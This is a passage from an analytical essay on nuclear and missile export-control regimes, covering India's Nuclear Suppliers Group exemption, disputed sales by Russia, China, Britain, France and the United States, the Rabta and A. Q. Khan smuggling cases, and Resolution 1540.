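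Trade in uranium has been much larger. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply India with nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, for about C$2.6 billion. That is roughly 940 tonnes of uranium a year, about a fifth of what Australia produced in 2024.

Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but completed the arrangements for exporting uranium only in July 2026. Uzbekistan and India were discussing long-term supply that September, according to World Nuclear News' *India and Uzbekistan eye uranium deal as ties grow* (2026). In November, Kemelova (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China* that Kazakhstan had also signed new contracts with India.

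By April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 reactors. Its nuclear generating capacity had grown from about 4 gigawatts in 2007 to 8.8 in 2026, but its goal had been 20 gigawatts by 2020.

### More inspection, and what it leaves out

The exemption's defenders argued that it brought India closer to the rules that other countries follow. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the exemption a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". Their strongest evidence is the number of reactors under inspection. India had six before the deal, and since imported fuel may go only to inspected facilities, it must now have at least 16. It has also kept its moratorium on testing. By 2008 the full-scope condition had been in force for 16 years without persuading India to open its whole programme, so it seems unlikely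 that keeping the condition would soon have done so.

Kimball (2008), writing for the Arms Control Association, called the exemption a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued that India's political promises could not replace the legal obligations that NPT members accept. India had not promised to stop producing material for bombs, and it chose which reactors to open to inspection. In 2026, 16 of India's 24 operating reactors run on imported fuel. That leaves eight others, the same number that India kept outside inspection in 2006. The added inspections help ensure that foreign reactors and fuel stay in civilian use, but they do not limit what India does at uninspected sites.

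Kimball also feared that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose India mines 400 tonnes a year, while its inspected reactors need 300 tonnes and its other reactors need 200. It is 100 tonnes short, so using uranium for weapons would mean generating less electricity. If it imports 300 tonnes for the inspected reactors, its other reactors still use 200 tonnes of its own uranium, but the remaining 200 could go to weapons. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because no imported uranium would have entered a military facility.

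Ashley Tellis, an adviser to the American negotiators, thought India did not need this help. He calculated that its eight uninspected reactors could produce over 12,000 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for more than 2,000 bombs, from India's own uranium reserves. That answers the claim that India lacked uranium in the ground, but it doesn't fully answer Kimball, because a country with large reserves can still mine too little each year to supply both its power stations and its weapons programme. India has enlarged its arsenal since 2008, but it doesn't publish how it divides its uranium, so outsiders can't tell how much the imports contributed. Mukherji (2026) raised the worry about imports again in *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*, after Australia's agreement in July.

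The exemption contradicted a political commitment that all the group's members shared as parties to the NPT. As WILPF noted, the treaty's members had agreed in 1995 that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards. WILPF also claimed that the exemption violated the NPT itself and a 1998 Security Council resolution, but that claim is too strong. The treaty requires inspection only of the nuclear items supplied, which the exemption preserves, and the resolution merely encouraged states to prevent exports that could help India's or Pakistan's weapons programmes.

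The exemption applies to India by name, and this is the central issue in the debate over precedent. Pakistan could take every step listed in paragraph 2 and still not qualify. Supporters could reply that the two countries' records differed. Nicholas Burns, one of the deal's chief American negotiators, pointed out that India had not spread nuclear technology to other states, while Pakistan's leading nuclear procurement agent had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Critics answered that a country outside the treaty had gained the trade that others had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. China's later reactor sales to Pakistan are weak evidence that the exemption set a precedent, because China justified them by citing older contracts.

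### Why membership proved harder

The exemption lets India buy nuclear goods but gives it no say in the group's decisions. India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. US Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to several doubtful governments asking them not to block India. France, Russia and Britain also supported India, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016). But China objected even to formally discussing the applications and insisted that NPT membership was a prerequisite for joining the group.

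The group's own guidance, adopted in 2001, is less strict and lists NPT membership as one of five factors for members to consider. France was a founding member while it was still outside the treaty. China was also protecting its ally Pakistan. It made clear that it would not agree to admit India unless this in effect opened the way for Pakistan too, and argued that admitting one country outside the treaty without general criteria would discriminate against the others.

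Other governments also wanted criteria, whatever they thought of China's motives. When the members met in Seoul in June 2016, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa and Turkey supported China's objection, according to diplomats quoted in Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China*. Four of these seven had been among the six main objectors in 2008 but had given way then. In 2016 a much larger country was openly leading the opposition. In the model of the objectors, China bore most of the pressure and could withstand it.

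Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, then tried to draft criteria that would admit India and could also apply to later candidates. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the criteria favoured India over Pakistan. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the other three groups, partly to strengthen its case for admission. This may not have helped, since an official from one Nuclear Suppliers Group member told Hibbs, without giving details, that India "has been difficult" in those groups. Hibbs also reports that a significant number of members did not favour admitting India.

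In June 2026, India was still seeking support for its membership bid, and Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to it, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. The delay has little effect on India's trade because the exemption already gives it access to foreign reactors and fuel. But without membership, India cannot veto changes to the rules or Pakistan's application.

### When the main sponsor wants the exception

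The Nuclear Suppliers Group relied heavily on American pressure to make suppliers refuse sales. In 2008 the United States used that pressure to make governments permit sales to India, and no opposing country could match it. Although every member had a veto, the group's neutral rule had little protection once the United States, its most powerful defender, wanted an exception.

The procedure still had some effect. The United States needed every member's consent, which took three years of negotiation, an inspection agreement and public commitments from India. If the United States had instead claimed that an existing exception covered its sales, as Russia did when it supplied fuel to India on safety grounds, India would have had less reason to offer the agreement or the commitments. The condition also stayed in force for every other non-nuclear-weapon state.

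The group could instead have set neutral conditions under which any country outside the NPT would qualify, including a clean record on exports, which would have excluded Pakistan at the time. Such conditions would have given other countries a standard to work towards. They would also have required the United States to accept future applicants it did not favour, and India to accept that it was not a special case. The United States secured an exemption specifically for India in 2008, which left the group without agreed criteria when India applied for membership eight years later.

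## Sales and reinterpretations by members outside the agreed rules

In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for permission before it traded with India. Other members have acted without permission, and so has the United States under the missile regime. A transfer or policy is a defection if it breaks the agreed rules or makes them ineffective. Governments rarely admit to defecting and usually argue that the rules, properly read, allow what they are doing. The argument they choose affects what happens to the rule afterwards.

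| What the seller argued | Main case |
|---|---|
| The buyer needs the goods for safety | Russian fuel for India's Tarapur reactors |
| An agreement older than the rule covers the sale | Chinese reactors for Pakistan |
| The item falls below the limits on the list | The British–French Black Shaheen cruise missile for the United Arab Emirates |
| The rule allows more than members had assumed | American exports of large drones |

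### Russian fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur power station in western India has two American-built reactors, for which the United States supplied fuel until 1980. IAEA inspectors monitor both, but India does not accept full-scope safeguards, so from 1992 the nuclear group's rules generally barred members from selling it fuel. In August 2000 Russia agreed to supply some anyway. It relied on the exception for items essential to the safe operation of an inspected facility, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

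The guidelines don't explain what "essential" means. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a 2013 brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes a definition that members worked out in the 1990s but kept out of the published text. Under it, the goods had to be essential to prevent or correct a radiation hazard that seriously endangered the public, with no other realistic way to do so. At a special meeting in late 2000, Russia presented two technical arguments about a potential hazard. Other members replied that the hazard had to be imminent, and that a country that could avert it alone should not benefit from the exception.

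The critics seem to have had the better argument. An operator that runs short of fuel can shut its reactors down, so a shortage threatened India's electricity supply more directly than public safety. But the group could not rule against Russia without Russia's consent. An "overwhelming majority" of the 39 members objected, according to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001), but Russia still shipped the fuel in February 2001. The United States called this a violation and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement, but the group had no penalty to impose.

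Russia used the same exception again in March 2006. An official quoted by the Indian Embassy in Washington said a fuel shortage would have affected Tarapur's operation "under reliable and safe conditions", a much looser test than an imminent hazard. Asked whether Russia needed the group's approval, the official answered that Russia had notified the group and named the clause. The news came only weeks after the United States and India agreed on their own nuclear deal (RFE/RL, 2006), so Washington was in a poor position to complain. After the 2008 exemption, Russia no longer needed the safety argument to sell India fuel.

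The safety exception is of limited use to other sellers because it applies only to facilities that already exist. A supplier can use it to justify selling fuel or spare parts, but not a new power station.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China wanted to build new reactors in Pakistan and relied on the grandfather clause, which lets a member complete deals it made before it accepted the rules. The clause covers "agreements or contracts" but doesn't define either. Russia had already invoked it in the mid-1990s, when it began to claim that a 1988 Soviet deal to build two reactors at Kudankulam in India predated the 1992 rules. The Arms Control Association reported that the two governments had reached only an understanding, with no official agreement and no money paid, and that the United States therefore rejected the claim.

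China studied the clause before it joined the group. In 2001 a Chinese ambassador told the group's chair that the full-scope condition could affect existing and future cooperation with Pakistan, according to IDSA. The next year Chinese officials asked how the group handled existing contracts and learned that members disagreed about when the clause applied. China applied for membership in January 2004, committed to building a second reactor at Chashma, Pakistan, in May, and became a member in June.

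Accounts differ on what China promised the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Hibbs (2010), in *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, writes that China told the members its cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered the second Chashma reactor, small research reactors and fuel for all of these. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, adds, citing people who were there, that China said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any more power reactors. IDSA thinks China is very unlikely to have given up future sales after taking such care to protect them. Hibbs's version has better evidence, since IDSA is only inferring from China's earlier behaviour. But even in his version, China may have given only a statement of intention.

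At a trade exhibition in Beijing in March 2010, Hibbs saw two more Chashma reactors on a Chinese state company's list of construction projects. Before the group's plenary that June, he said China could request an exemption like India's, claim that the grandfather clause covered the reactors, or ignore the guidelines. The United States said China should request an exemption. Some members disagreed because a request would expose them to Chinese pressure, and China might threaten to leave the group if the request failed.

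At the plenary, several governments, including the United States, asked China to explain its plans. Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that current and future exports would follow the guidelines. In September 2010, China said that its 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered the third and fourth reactors.

This argument has no obvious limit. IDSA mentions an even older agreement, signed in 1986 for an indefinite period, that lists building power reactors as a possible field of cooperation. If a general agreement like that is enough, China can sell Pakistan any number of reactors, and joining the group made no difference to their nuclear trade. But if the clause covers only contracts for particular reactors, China broke the rule by supplying the third and fourth Chashma units.

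The members never settled the question. In March 2011 the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement for the two reactors without objection, according to Sharad Joshi of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A senior American official said the same month that building them would be "inconsistent" with China's commitments, but the United States did not try to stop the project. Joshi suggests this was because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and China's support for sanctions on Iran. The group's public statement after its June 2011 plenary did not mention the sale.

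Joshi expected China to find it very hard to claim that the old agreement covered any further reactors. But by late 2013, China was preparing to build 1,000-megawatt units at Karachi, each about three times as powerful as those at Chashma. IDSA correctly predicted that the sale would go through without the group agreeing on whether the rules allowed it. The two Karachi reactors began supplying power in 2021 and 2022.

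China faced few consequences for any of this. Hibbs wrote in 2010 that other members had some leverage, because China needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan and technical support from foreign companies. But he also warned that driving China out of the group would be dangerous, because its share of the nuclear trade was growing fast. Pakistan's atomic energy commission had hoped that the Chashma project would loosen the group's embargo and "prompt other [nuclear power plant] suppliers to follow suit", but no other country has sold Pakistan a power reactor since.

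### How far the India exemption caused the Chinese sales

In April 2005 Pakistani officials announced that China would provide two more 300-megawatt reactors. President Bush and Prime Minister Singh issued their joint statement on the American deal with India three months later, and they had kept the plan secret even from senior members of Congress. These dates don't fit the simplest version of the argument, made by some analysts, that the Chinese sales were a response to the American deal. IDSA concludes that the deal had nothing to do with the sales.

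That conclusion goes too far, because China had planned the sale but not yet completed it. Joshi reports that Pakistan wanted to complete the agreement in 2006, but China preferred to wait and see whether India got its exemption. In a leaked American cable from that year, a Chinese official called reports of a two-reactor deal baseless and said China would respect its obligations as a member. The official may have been hiding the plan, but even so, the denial suggests that China expected an open sale to harm its interests. China confirmed the sale only in 2010, when its officials cited the American deal with India to justify it.

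In the inequality for supplier restraint, the exemption mainly reduced s, the value of what others offer a supplier for refusing a sale or threaten it with for selling. The United States had pressed China to accept an exception for India, and Hibbs observes that this made it harder for Washington to complain about the sale to Pakistan. The exemption may also have raised g, since helping Pakistan keep up with India mattered more to China once India could buy reactors from everyone. Profit was probably not China's main motive, because it reportedly offered soft loans for up to 82% of the cost. China would probably have tried to sell the reactors anyway, but the exemption made the sale less politically damaging and may have determined its timing.

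### The Black Shaheen cruise missile

In the nuclear cases, nobody disputed that the goods were listed. But members have disagreed about whether some cruise missiles are listed, because a missile's range depends on how it flies.

In 1998 France announced that it would sell the Black Shaheen, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile, to the United Arab Emirates. It was an export version of a missile that Britain and France had developed together (Storm Shadow in Britain, SCALP in France). The United States objected that the missile exceeded the MTCR's Category I threshold, so the strong presumption of denial applied. Britain and France had calculated its range at sea level, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), although the missile flies at higher altitudes, where it uses fuel more efficiently.

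For example, suppose a missile carries 140 kilograms of fuel and burns 0.5 kilograms per kilometre at sea level and 0.35 at high altitude. Its range is 280 kilometres if measured at sea level and 400 if measured at high altitude. With a 500-kilogram warhead, it would be in Category I by the high-altitude measure, but by the sea-level measure it would fall short of the 300 kilometres that both categories require of a complete missile. These fuel figures are invented, but an American military intelligence centre put the Black Shaheen's range at about 400 kilometres or more.

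Britain had been stricter with a rival design from GEC-Marconi, a British company competing for the same order. The UK Ministry of Defence rejected the company's first proposal because the missile's range would be too easy to increase. The ministry later approved a revised version, the journalist Douglas Barrie reported at the time.

By July 2002 the members had been debating the Black Shaheen for four years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). France and Britain went ahead with the sale despite American objections. That year, at American urging, the regime adopted its present definition of range, which assumes the most fuel-efficient flight. France and Britain could have blocked this change but didn't, perhaps because it no longer threatened their sale.

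In January 2004 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that members still disagreed, despite the new definition, about whether buyers could modify particular missiles to fly further. Some had raised questions about the BrahMos, which Russia was developing with India and which has an official range of 290 kilometres, just under the threshold. A Russian defence official later said one reason not to sell the missile to other countries was that its range could easily be extended.

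The stricter text did not end exports of the British–French missile either. Britain appears to have agreed around 2009 to supply Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, though neither government had confirmed this by 2011. Arms Control Wonk inferred the deal from evidence such as a photograph of a Saudi aircraft carrying the missile and a company report of £1.2 billion in new weapons orders. It had expected loud American protests but reported almost none. It noted that Lockheed Martin, an American company, could not sell a similar missile because of rules that its competitors ignored.

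### American drones

The United States wanted a strict reading of the missile rules when France and Britain were selling, but later chose a looser one for its own drones. Large military drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper are in Category I, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers to China and Israel, which are outside the regime.

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which would lift the presumption of denial. Cruise missiles would stay under the old rule. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, writes in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and that the United States revised it repeatedly.

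Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" partners for the failure and hinted at Russia, but American allies also opposed the plan. *US declares it will breach arms control agreement to sell more drones* (2020), by the campaign group Drone Wars, names Britain, Canada, France and Germany among the countries that Washington could not persuade. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies asked the United States not to reinterpret the rule on its own. Russia's foreign ministry warned that the plan would deal the regime a severe blow, as Business Recorder (2020) reported that June.

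On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the speed limit for its own exports. The White House called this an exercise of "national discretion" and urged other members to adopt the same standard.

Ford's defence was that a presumption of denial is not a ban. He compared it to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, which evidence can overcome. This is a fair reading of the text, which allows Category I exports on "rare occasions" and leaves the decision to each government. But courts apply that test to each defendant separately, and the United States declared the presumption of denial overcome for a whole class of drones before it had seen any application. The drones remained under control, because American officials would still judge each sale on its merits and demand assurances about its use, but applications no longer faced a presumption of denial.

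The case for the policy itself was stronger. Slow drones are poor vehicles for nuclear weapons, and two RAND reports played down the risk that hostile actors would convert drones into cruise missiles. If a buyer can turn to China instead, an American refusal is also unlikely to stop the purchase, which makes p in the inequality small. But Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, doubted that the change would win many sales, arguing that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that were never in Category I (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*).

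The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and in January 2025 went further by taking a more flexible approach to certain Category I exports. It also appears to have narrowed the regime's one outright ban, on selling production facilities for Category I items. According to the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025), the ban now seems to cover only complete facilities that can make such a system independently. On that reading, an American company could help an ally make some of a missile's parts, as long as the ally could not build the whole missile alone.

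In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that officials would review drone exports much as they review exports of fighter aircraft, which have pilots and so fall outside the MTCR. An American official quoted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) said the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider". The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, according to Reuters (2025). The State Department still described the MTCR as an important part of American policy.

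Some American analysts want to go much further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that the controls drove allies to build their own drone industries and opened the market to China, and that the United States should now deliberately spread its missiles and drones to allies. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that looser rules for drones could legitimise looser rules for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The January 2025 policy partly supports his warning, since it covers missiles as well as drones. The sales of Tomahawk cruise missiles to Australia and Japan are weaker evidence, because Washington approved both in 2023, before that policy.

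Other members objected to the 2020 change beforehand but did not punish the United States afterwards. There is little sign that they formally adopted its speed limit. The group held no plenaries in 2024 or 2025, so members had no regular occasion to respond together to the later changes.

At least one other partner has sold large drones. Turkey joined the regime in 1997, and its best-known drone, the TB2, is light enough to avoid the strictest rules. But in 2023 it signed a deal worth about $3 billion to sell the much larger Akinci to Saudi Arabia, which will help produce it, according to Aviation Week's *Turkey's Drone Diplomacy Scores Saudi Success*. Air Recognition's *Saudi Arabia signs historical deal with Türkiye to acquire Akinci UCAVs* (2023) puts the drone's payload at more than 1,350 kilograms. A long-endurance drone of that size almost certainly belongs in Category I, and producing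 it abroad might also breach the ban on exporting production facilities. Turkey had its own commercial reasons for the deal, so the American example may not have influenced it. But the United States could hardly have objected by citing a presumption it had set aside for its own slow drones.

### Which defections change the rule

A seller that claims an exception accepts that the rule binds everyone else. Russia had shipped fuel to Tarapur, but in 2008 it still needed the group's exemption before it could sell India four more reactors. China's argument did more damage, because its old agreement with Pakistan has no end date and can cover every future reactor. The full-scope condition now has almost no effect between China and Pakistan. But a supplier without an old agreement of its own cannot use the argument, so the damage has stayed within that one relationship.

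Disputes over measurement can spread more easily, since any manufacturer can calculate range at sea level. They are also easier to fix, because members can agree on a definition without anyone having to admit a breach. The Black Shaheen dispute changed the rule in the direction the objectors wanted. But the reported Saudi sale suggests that a clearer rule doesn't help much when members stop objecting to breaches.

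The American reinterpretation did the most to change the rule in practice, though the wording stayed the same. It applies to a whole class of goods and many possible buyers, it has no end date, and any other partner can copy it. It also exposed a weakness in the consensus requirement, which let the other partners block an amendment but not a new reading of the existing text. The United States got most of what it wanted for its own exports without their consent.

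None of the sellers in the four main cases faced a serious penalty. All of them (Russia, China, France, Britain and the United States) are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and other members needed their cooperation on many other issues. Smaller suppliers may have found it harder to defect. If pressure stopped them before they signed a contract, there would probably be no public record, so the known cases may make defection look easier than it usually is.

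## Enforcement by national authorities and the networks that evaded it

The sellers in the disputes over Tarapur, Chashma and the Black Shaheen were governments, or companies acting with their governments' approval. Other companies sell in secret, and the supplier groups have no inspectors to catch them, court to try them or penalties to impose. According to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, the NPT and the IAEA also lack enforcement power. Each government therefore has to police its own exporters, and other governments can only share what they know or apply pressure.

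### Customs, intelligence and American sanctions

Licensing offices and customs services handle most enforcement, usually with few staff. In the late 1980s, West Germany's licensing office had about 80 staff for some 80,000 applications a year, or four to five per person each working day (Zanders, *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, 1990). Few of the staff had technical expertise. Belgian customs officers physically checked no more than 2% of shipments.

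Intelligence agencies can tell these officials where to look. According to Brockmann, the Australia Group holds a regular meeting, the Enforcement Exchange, where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers compare cases and methods. But only the government of the country where a company operates can search its offices or prosecute its managers, so a warning from abroad is useful only if that government acts on it.

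The United States also punishes foreign companies directly. A 1990 law requires the president to impose sanctions on foreigners who knowingly help certain missile programmes with MTCR-listed goods, though the president can waive the sanctions. In May 1992 the United States sanctioned the Russian space company Glavkosmos and India's space agency under this law because Russia was selling India the technology for a rocket engine. The next year Russia agreed to sell finished engines and withhold the technology, and gained access to American space business. The United States had used both a threat and a reward to raise s in the inequality for supplier restraint.

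Sanctions work less well on people who don't need the American market or can trade under other names. The United States first sanctioned Li Fangwei, a Chinese dealer in missile materials, in the 2000s, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged him with using front companies to keep trading in dollars. The 1990 law also generally exempts exports that an MTCR partner has lawfully approved, so it can be used against smugglers but not against a sale like the Black Shaheen.

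Since the late 1970s, American law has also threatened whole countries with sanctions for nuclear weapons work. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that these sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way. He argues that their success is hidden because countries deterred by the threat never start a programme and so never face sanctions.

### The German firms behind Rabta

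In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, with equipment from companies in several countries. The main supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a struggling firm in south-western Germany. It took its orders from Ihsan Barbouti, a businessman with close ties to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The contract was worth $150 million, and the firm's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, made a $12 million profit, according to TIME's *West Germany the Wages of Death*.

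Imhausen disguised the Rabta plant by setting up a company in Hong Kong, building a real factory there and calling both projects "Pharma 150". Suppliers could then believe they were equipping a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. Siemens, for example, sold an electronic control system to an Imhausen subsidiary, apparently for Hong Kong, and it ended up in Rabta. Salzgitter, a state-owned West German company, drew up plans for the plant.

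The disguise worked because officials judged exports largely by their declared destination. West Germany had required licences for equipment suited to making chemical weapons since August 1984. From that November, if an application named Libya as the destination, the licensing office also had to refer it to the federal government. An order for Hong Kong didn't trigger this extra check.

Exporters could also evade the controls by shipping through Belgium. In February 1986 the ship *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg, officially bound for Hong Kong, and took on chemicals in Antwerp. Investigators believed that an Antwerp trading company, Cross Link, sent the cargo to Tripoli with false freight papers. Belgium required no permit for chemicals in transit, and its customs service accepted "Destination sea" on transit documents. The police later arrested two Belgians for fraud and forgery, but prosecutors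 couldn't charge them over the shipments themselves.

The West German government had plenty of warning. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, first reported in April 1980 that German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant. The American senator Jesse Helms, who put a condensed version of Bonn's chronology into the Congressional Record, counted 24 such BND reports before the scandal broke in January 1989 (Helms (1989), in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*). The West German embassy in Moscow named Imhausen and described the Hong Kong cover in a message that the chronology dates to July 1984, though its place among the entries suggests 1985. The American embassy also named Imhausen in May 1988. Chancellor Helmut Kohl received his first briefing that October.

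Helms concluded that officials kept quiet because they knew their superiors didn't want to hear accusations against exporters. That fits West Germany's permissive record in the 1980s, but Zanders suggests a less damning explanation for some of the delay. The BND had believed for more than five years that Libya had another chemical weapons plant, near Abu Kammash, and withdrew that assessment in October 1988. This mistake may have made the government hesitate over Rabta. The Germans also gave American warnings less weight because the United States had bombed Tripoli in 1986 and was openly hostile to Gaddafi.

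After the *New York Times* reported the story on 1 January 1989, customs police searched three companies and the homes of a dozen executives within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Police Raid Firms Tied to Libya Plant*. Publicity prompted the searches after private warnings had failed to. Hippenstiel-Imhausen was sentenced to five years in prison in 1990, but prosecutors could charge him only with export violations and tax evasion. The engineer who helped design the plant was jailed for 14 months the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

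The main failure at Rabta was that the West German government did not investigate a company its own officials had named. A longer list of controlled goods would not have corrected that.

The scandal led West Germany to change its law. Companies could previously, in theory, get a licence for most dealings in chemical weapons. According to Kelle's *Preventing Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, a 1990 reform banned these dealings outright, raised the penalties, covered negligence and applied to Germans acting abroad. The governing Christian Democrats had delayed parts of the reform, and the United States responded by refusing to relax some CoCom restrictions. Belgium began to require transit permits for nine chemicals in December 1989. The Australia Group's members later extended their common controls from chemicals to the equipment for making them.

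Libya turned to other suppliers. According to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian, a company in Bombay supplied equipment for Rabta, and a man named Berger watched Indian engineers install it in 1994. A court later convicted Berger. India didn't join the Australia Group until 2018, so the group's rules had not bound the Indian government.

### A. Q. Khan's network of workshops

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan and used them to build an enrichment plant there. European companies sold him much of the equipment, often legally. When his buyers ordered electrical inverters to drive the centrifuges from Britain in the late 1970s, Britain didn't control their export. After it restricted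 complete inverters, the buyers tried to get the components.

In the late 1980s Khan and his associates turned from buying to selling. They supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya a nuclear weapon design. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Each needed roughly a hundred different parts, so the network could divide the work among many workshops, none of which had to make anything that looked like a centrifuge.

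SCOPE, a factory in Malaysia, made thousands of precision aluminium parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million. Khan's main business partner, B. S. A. Tahir, arranged the contract through Dubai, and a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised production. SCOPE's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police cleared the company. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan were all outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Malaysia had no general law on exporting dual-use goods. Its customs officers therefore had no licence to ask for, even if a German official might have found the order suspicious.

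The network also had workshops in Turkey and South Africa, which had both joined the group by 2000. Companies in Turkey worked on motors and electronics, and one in South Africa built a system of pipes for feeding gas into the centrifuges. Bringing Malaysia into the group would have helped, but it would not have shut the network down.

American and British intelligence agencies, not licensing officers, uncovered the Libyan deal. They had been following the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December.

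Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands twice, in 1975 and 1986, not to act against Khan so that the agency could follow his contacts. If he was right, the CIA's wish to gather intelligence delayed enforcement, as commercial interests had in West Germany.

Few of those involved spent long in prison. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him. Malaysia held Tahir without trial until 2008. Two men in South Africa received suspended sentences. Tinner and his relatives pleaded guilty in Switzerland in 2012 but did not have to return to prison. The United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies linked to the network in January 2009.

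### Resolution 1540

The United States had proposed a Security Council resolution on weapons trafficking in September 2003, and the exposure of Khan's network made the case for it much stronger. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for it after stressing that it wouldn't apply to past conduct.

The resolution is binding on every UN member, including those that belong to no supplier group. It requires them to:

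- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
- pass and enforce laws against such activities;
- secure related materials and control their export, transit and transhipment, with penalties for violations.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This fits Pakistan's account that A. Q. Khan acted alone. Many outsiders doubt that account, because he ran a government laboratory and Pakistani military aircraft reportedly carried some of the goods.

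The resolution gave governments a legal duty and a reason to ask for help, and several countries the network had used changed their laws. Pakistan passed an export control act later in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The nuclear group also made catch-all controls compulsory in 2004, which mattered because many of the network's purchases had been just outside the control lists.

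In practice, Resolution 1540 is weaker than its legal form suggests. It calls for "appropriate effective" controls but doesn't define them, and it only encourages states to draw up control lists. A Security Council committee reviews national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it can't punish anyone. States were supposed to send their first reports within six months, but 17 had not done so by the end of 2016. The reports list laws, so the committee can learn little from them about whether customs officers apply those laws. Malaysia, where Khan's network had taken less than two years to get its parts made and shipped, took six years to pass its export control law.

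### Hiding violations to protect the rules

In the Rabta case, publicity forced a reluctant government to act. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity can also do harm, because news of a violation can lead other states to break the rule. The violation may threaten them directly, or it may convince them that breaking the rule is common and carries little stigma.

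A simplified version of their model shows the first effect. Suppose a country suspects that a neighbour is secretly building a bomb. The country keeps to the rules as long as

c > v + r × d

Here c is the value the country places on keeping to the rules, v is what it would gain from a bomb whether or not its neighbour has one, d is the extra value of a bomb if the neighbour does have one, and r is the probability it assigns to the neighbour having a programme. Let c be 50, v be 30 and d be 40. If the country thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the neighbour is cheating, the right-hand side is 40, which is less than c, and it complies. If a well-informed power publishes proof that the neighbour is cheating, r becomes 1, the right-hand side rises to 70, which is more than c, and the country starts its own programme.

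A state with proof of a violation should therefore publish it if doing so would make the violator stop, or if no other state would respond by arming. Otherwise it is better off keeping quiet. Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases, relying heavily on declassified American documents.

| Did Washington expect to reverse the programme? | Did it see a high risk that others would follow? | What it did | Cases |
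|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Hid what it knew | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| No | No | Publicised it | Argentina, Brazil |
| Yes | Either | Publicised it | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 |

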